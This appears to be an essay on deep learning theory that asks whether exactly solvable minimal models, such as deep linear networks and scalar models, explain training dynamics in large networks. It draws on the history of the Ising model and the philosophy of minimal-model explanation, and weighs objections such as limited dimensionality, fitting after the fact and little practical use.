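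*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes how attention trains from small starting weights by linearizing the equations around each saddle point. In the first stage, the weights outside the attention block settle into a single pattern while the query and key weights remain tiny. This takes a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the starting size of the weights. The process resembles the escape from the origin in linear networks, except that the attention weights grow only after the other layers.

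The order of learning also depends on the training method. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent in transformers with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. With SAM, the model learns the different directions of the data more evenly, so gradient-flow predictions of separate learning stages need not hold.

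*Learning Less Is More* (2026) reports that slowing the learning of the upper layers' query and key weights improves language-model pretraining. The ReLU analysis suggests a change in the same direction, since the slowdown lets the lower layers learn faster relative to the upper ones. But the paper attributes the benefit to preventing the upper layers from developing sharp attention patterns before the lower layers have stable features. Its explanation does not involve an imbalance between two layers' weights, and its experiments were not designed to test the solvable models, so the agreement in direction gives the ReLU theory little support.

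## The argument for studying minimal models, and the objections

Published tests on larger networks mostly confirm that some quantity rises or falls as a solvable model predicts, which is too little to justify studying these models. Researchers therefore also appeal to a general argument from the natural sciences:

1. Natural scientists learn how controllable parameters cause phenomena by solving minimal models.
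2. Neural networks show regularities that do not depend on most of their details.
3. A solvable network that shows one of these regularities therefore explains it in large networks too.

Xu and Ziyin rely on the first premise when they write that scientists solve minimal models to understand "how controllable parameters are causally related to phenomena". An exact solution suits this purpose because one formula covers every value of a parameter. In the scalar model, R = sqrt(c² + 4s²) gives the effect of any imbalance c on the speed of learning. With simulations alone, a researcher must train a network for each value of c and cannot be sure the trend continues beyond the values tried.

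Simon and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They predict a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, based on aggregate quantities such as the loss and its curvature. They count solvable models among five signs that this theory is emerging. The others are simplifying limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and behavior that many different networks share. They compare deep linear networks, kernel regression and multi-index models (where the target depends on only a few directions of the input) to the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model of magnetism.

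Their claim for solvable models is weaker than step 3. They value the models as a source of intuition, because solving one reveals phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the solvable cases, so these cases are useful for checking a proposed theory.

For the second premise, they point out that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of vision and language models also become more alike as the models improve, although this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Networks also learn some components of a task before others, which is the regularity closest to the solvable models. Small starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen this tendency.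 It still depends on some details, however, since sharpness-aware minimization evens out the order of learning.

### From resemblance to explanation

Step 3 does not follow from the premises, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, suppose a single unit with one weight and a sigmoid activation, f = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), is trained towards a target of 1. From w = −5, gradient flow needs 148 units of time to raise the output from 0.007 to 0.1 and only 18 more to reach 0.5. The loss curve has a plateau and then a drop, as in a two-layer linear network, but this model has no second layer. Its plateau occurs because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, which makes the gradient tiny.

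A linear network therefore shows one way a plateau can arise. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, and it is only an illustration until someone shows that a particular large network plateaus for the same reason. Interventions can supply that evidence. Making the layers unequal removes a linear network's plateau, but this intervention cannot be applied to the sigmoid unit, which has only one layer. The experiment that merged the query and key weights of attention heads was a test of this kind, and it changed the number of drops in the loss.

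The physical examples matter for different reasons. The harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring, describes many systems because almost any smooth force is nearly proportional to displacement close to a stable equilibrium. The kernel regime is justified similarly, because any smooth network is nearly linear in its weights when they move only a short distance. Hydrogen is a real atom, and the solution of its equation closely matches its measured spectrum. The nearest counterpart to hydrogen is the solvable approximation of word2vec, which is close to an algorithm that people have used in practice.

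Deep linear networks are only partly justified in this way. Tanh is nearly linear near zero, so a tanh network behaves like a linear network while its hidden values are small. This approximation holds during the first plateau when training starts from small weights, but not after the hidden values have grown. ReLU has a kink at zero, so shrinking the weights does not make a ReLU network any more linear.

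#### What philosophers require of a minimal model

The Ising model reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down, which no real magnet resembles in detail. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such a model explains because scientists can show that the details that differ among systems in a class are irrelevant to their large-scale behavior, not because the model has features in common with real systems.

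Their main example models a fluid as particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid is built like that, yet the averaged motion reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a procedure that repeatedly replaces small groups of particles with their averages. Details that fade away under this averaging cannot matter at large scales. Systems that reach the same endpoint form a universality class, and for fluids the features that survive are locality, conservation and symmetry.

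The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out and tries to answer:

- If the model and the fluid merely belong to the same class, the fluid should explain the model as much as the reverse.
- Membership in the class is itself a common feature, so the account does not differ from those it rejects.
- An explanation does not fail because it leaves its own premises unexplained.

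The paper replies to the first and third objections that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behavior of any particular fluid. Without the argument about irrelevant details, the match between the grid and the fluid could be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to trust it. The paper replies to the second objection that a shared endpoint explains something only together with an account of why the averaging keeps the relevant details.

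Lange's third objection suggests a second way to explain a large network. If the network's layers speed up each other's learning as in the linear model, that model explains the network's plateau, even if nobody knows how common this mechanism is. The layers of a two-layer ReLU network do this, because each unit follows the linear network's coupled equations with its own error term.

No published work has identified a universality class for stagewise learning as the renormalization group does for fluids. The closest results concern vanishingly small starting weights, where the plateaus become so long that many details of training no longer matter. In this limit, the algorithm of dormant and active units applies to a broad family of activation functions, but its proof covers only diagonal linear networks.

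### What the Ising chain hid

In the Ising model, neighboring arrows lower their energy by J if they point the same way and raise it by J if they do not. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 to explain ferromagnetism, the ability of iron to stay magnetized without an outside field. Lenz's student Ernst Ising solved it for a chain of arrows in a paper of 1925. In a field H, the magnetization as a fraction of its maximum is

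m = sinh(H/kT) / sqrt(sinh²(H/kT) + e^(−4J/kT))

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At any temperature above zero, m vanishes when H does, so the chain is not a ferromagnet.

The chain can look like a magnet in a weak field. At kT = J/2, a field one-twentieth as strong as J produces 98% of the maximum magnetization. Without the field, the direction reverses about every 56 arrows on average, and stretches pointing in opposite directions cancel.

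Ising's result for the chain was correct, but he also argued that the three-dimensional model would show no ferromagnetism. In the same year, Karl Herzfeld objected that this would need a proof, as *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) recounts. Others disagreed about which simplification was to blame for the lack of ferromagnetism. Werner Heisenberg thought each spin had too few neighbors. Wolfgang Pauli suspected the single dimension, and said in 1930 that a three-dimensional version would very likely be ferromagnetic. John van Vleck suggested in 1932 that the problem was multiplying two plain numbers instead of two vectors.

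Pauli was right. In a chain, reversing every arrow beyond some point takes an energy of 2J, however many arrows reverse. On a square grid, a reversed island has a border, and each unit of border length adds 2J. The number of possible borders of length n around a given arrow grows no faster than n × 3^n, while the probability of each is at most e^(−2nJ/kT). At low temperature, this probability falls with n faster than the number of borders grows, so large islands are rare and most arrows keep a common direction. Rudolf Peierls gave this argument in 1936, with a gap that was closed in 1964.

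Peierls used only an inequality, but exact results followed. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the critical temperature of the square grid in 1941, and Lars Onsager calculated its free energy without a field in 1944. In 1952 Chen-Ning Yang showed that just below the critical temperature, the magnetization is proportional to the eighth root of the distance from it. Pierre Weiss's older theory, in which every arrow responds to the average of all the others, gives a square root. At 1% below the critical temperature, the exact magnetization is 0.69 of the maximum, while a version of Weiss's theory for two-state arrows gives 0.17.

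That approximation also predicts that a chain becomes ferromagnetic, which it does not. Physicists thus had one solvable simplification that wrongly suggested no dimension would have a transition, and another that predicted a transition in every dimension.

Folk (2022), in *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model*, notes that the Ising model still has no exact solution in three dimensions. It became a standard tool of physics anyway, and versions of it describe the ordering of atoms in alloys and the adsorption of gases on surfaces. De Oliveira found in 1991 that a related system outside thermal equilibrium has the same critical exponents, which suggests that interaction between neighbors and a choice of two states are the features that matter.

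### What inputs on a line might hide

Reducing the dimension of the data could hide something in the same way. In the scalar model, a large imbalance of either sign keeps the NTK nearly constant. With two white inputs and one hidden unit, a network with very unequal layers can still learn features. In the run with δ = −10, the hidden unit slowly turned towards the target, and the kernel distance ended well above that of the balanced run.

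The theorem that layer alignment never reverses direction also depends on the data having a single pattern. Take the example with two inputs, two outputs, and patterns of strength 3 and 1, each starting aligned and balanced at 0.001. Xu and Ziyin's general measure is the size of the product of two weight matrices divided by the product of their sizes. If the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, alignment in this example is

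sqrt(m_1² + m_2²) / (m_1 + m_2)

where m_1 and m_2 are the current strengths of the two patterns.

| Time t | Strong pattern m_1 | Weak pattern m_2 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 | 0.82 |
| End | 3.000 | 1.000 | 0.79 |

Alignment rises while the strong pattern dominates and falls when the network starts to learn the weak one. A researcher who applied the one-dimensional theorem to this run could mistake the fall for the network overshooting its target. The measure depends on both how well the layers match and how many patterns they carry, and with one input direction only the first can vary.

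Xu and Ziyin's list of three mechanisms also omits hidden units turning towards useful inputs, which requires more than one input direction. The three mechanisms still exist, because they appear in the solution. Ising wrongly inferred from his one-dimensional solution that there was no phase transition in higher dimensions. For networks too, claims that something cannot happen need the most checking in more dimensions.

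For many inputs, the next step may be to prove results without solving the model exactly, as Peierls did for the two-dimensional Ising model before Onsager solved it. The theorems about escape from the saddle point at the origin need no formula for the whole training path, and they cover correlated inputs.

### Chosen because they can be solved

Theorists study the models they can solve, but large networks may lack the property that makes those models solvable. Most of the exact solutions depend on conserved imbalances, and GELU activations, SiLU activations and practical optimizers all break this conservation. Solvable cases also tend to separate into parts that do not affect one another, so a collection of solved models underrepresents interactions. For example, when the initial weights are aligned, each pattern follows its own equation, but from a more general start a strong pattern can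 delay a weak one.

Physicists also choose problems they can solve, so convenience alone does not discredit a model. A model should be judged by whether its results still hold without the convenient assumption. The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguishes Galilean idealization, which distorts a problem to make it tractable and is meant to be removed later, from minimalist idealization, which keeps only the main causes. Putting all inputs on a line is a Galilean idealization, and it has proved hard to remove. Leaving out the activation function is a minimalist idealization only if the activation is irrelevant to the phenomenon.

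Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have described the removal of idealizations too rigidly, as a return to a fully realistic theory. Physicists also justify simplifications in more modest ways, by changing an assumption within a model, comparing different models or making measurements. All three checks are possible for neural networks, and the results are mixed:

- **Within a model.** Finite steps shrink the scalar model's imbalance by only 1.5% in a typical run with η = 0.1, so gradient flow is a good approximation there. With a large enough step, the run ends at a much flatter minimum.
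- **Between models.** A large positive imbalance puts a linear unit in the kernel regime, but a ReLU unit can still change its features substantially.
- **By measurement.** The solvable model of word embeddings came within 2 percentage points of word2vec on analogies.

### Functions that linear networks cannot learn

Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the target y is their product. Neither input alone is related to the target, so the average of y x^T is zero in both entries. In the theory of linear networks, training learns only from this average, so the network has nothing to learn. The best linear fit outputs zero for every input, but a small ReLU network can represent the product exactly.

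Linear models can show why networks learn strong patterns first, how layer sizes affect the speed of learning, and how a plateau depends on the starting weights. They cannot show which nonlinear features a ReLU network discovers or how it finds them, and much of what people mean by feature learning in large networks is this kind of discovery.

Simon and colleagues reply that deep linear networks and kernel methods are complementary, since the first are nonlinear in the weights and the second are nonlinear in the data. But combining the two solutions does not solve a network with both properties, where the features and the function change each other. Their list of open problems starts with finding a solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning. Theorists have solved special cases, including networks with quadratic activations, targets that depend on a few input directions, and some forms of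 attention, but no general framework unites them.

### Agreement found afterwards

Theorists usually know the phenomenon before they build the model. Researchers had seen plateaus and sudden drops in training curves long before the exact solution of 2013, so its plateau was not a successful prediction. With many simplified models to choose from, theorists can usually find one that reproduces a known phenomenon.

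Explaining a known fact can still be good evidence for a model if little in the model can be adjusted to fit that fact. Yang's exponent of 1/8 follows from the square grid without any fitted number. The predicted matrix for word embeddings likewise depends only on word counts and a fixed weighting. Predictions that alignment should rise or that small starting weights should help are much easier to satisfy, and they also follow from several rival explanations.

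Even a numerical match with a published prediction may not be evidence for the solvable model. The measured exponent for how far Kaiming networks move in the kernel phase agreed with the published prediction, but that prediction does not follow from the model.

Simon and colleagues accept the standard behind this objection, since they want learning mechanics to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They also name a test that the field has not passed, which is to predict how quickly the loss of large models falls with more data, computation and parameters. The loss follows a power law in each, and no theory can predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Theorists have derived exponents for deep linear networks, but only by assuming power-law data, so these results don't show that theory can predict the exponents for language models.

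### Little use in practice

Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Their main counterexample is the maximal update parameterization (μP), a rule for setting a network's starting weights and learning rates according to its width. It keeps feature learning equally strong at every width, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the settings in a large one. In transformers trained on a small text dataset, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths under μP but fell with width under the standard scheme. Imbue (2026), an AI company where Simon works, wrote in a blog post announcing the paper that developers now use μP to train large language models.

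It is debatable how much credit exact solutions deserve for μP. Its derivation tracks powers of the width and does not need a formula for the weights over time. Skeptics add that engineers could have found such rules by experiment, or by simple reasoning about a linear network with several layers. If simple reasoning about a linear network would have been enough, that supports studying minimal models, because the linear network already contains what matters for this problem. It would also show that a model can be useful without being solved completely.

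Research on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, supports the same conclusion. Researchers learned much about it by simulating toy networks, and this work helped inspire sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to find features in large language models. So a minimal model can be useful without an exact solution, and most of the exact solutions have had no comparable practical effect.

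Simon and colleagues also hope for other benefits, such as less trial and error, better datasets and a firmer basis for safety work, but these are still goals. They expect theories of single components to help before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. They point out that major sciences took decades to develop and that today's networks provide far more to measure.

### The data, the learned algorithm and the role of AI

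Some critics think the missing theory is a theory of the data. Different architectures and optimizers often reach similar results, so what they learn may depend mainly on regularities in language or images. These critics see the weak connection between sophisticated theory and leading models as a sign that theorists are studying the wrong part of the system. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory must cover both the data and the learning method. General theorems support this answer by showing that no learning method does well on every possible dataset, so success depends on a match between the data and the method's biases.

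Solvable models do include the data, but only as summary statistics. Training a two-layer linear network depends on the data only through the averages of x x^T and y x^T. Such statistics can be informative, as in the word-embedding model, where a table of word pairs accounts for most of what word2vec learned. Nobody knows which statistics would play this role for a deep nonlinear network.

Critics also note that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular trained network, so it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely agree, comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology. A theory with that scope would cover important aspects of deep learning, but less than their paper's title suggests.

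They respond to the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory first by saying that theory is already useful and that human experts will probably remain involved. They also argue, without relying on a forecast, that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand themselves, whoever discovers it. Small solvable models suit that purpose well because a reader can check the solution of the scalar model by hand.
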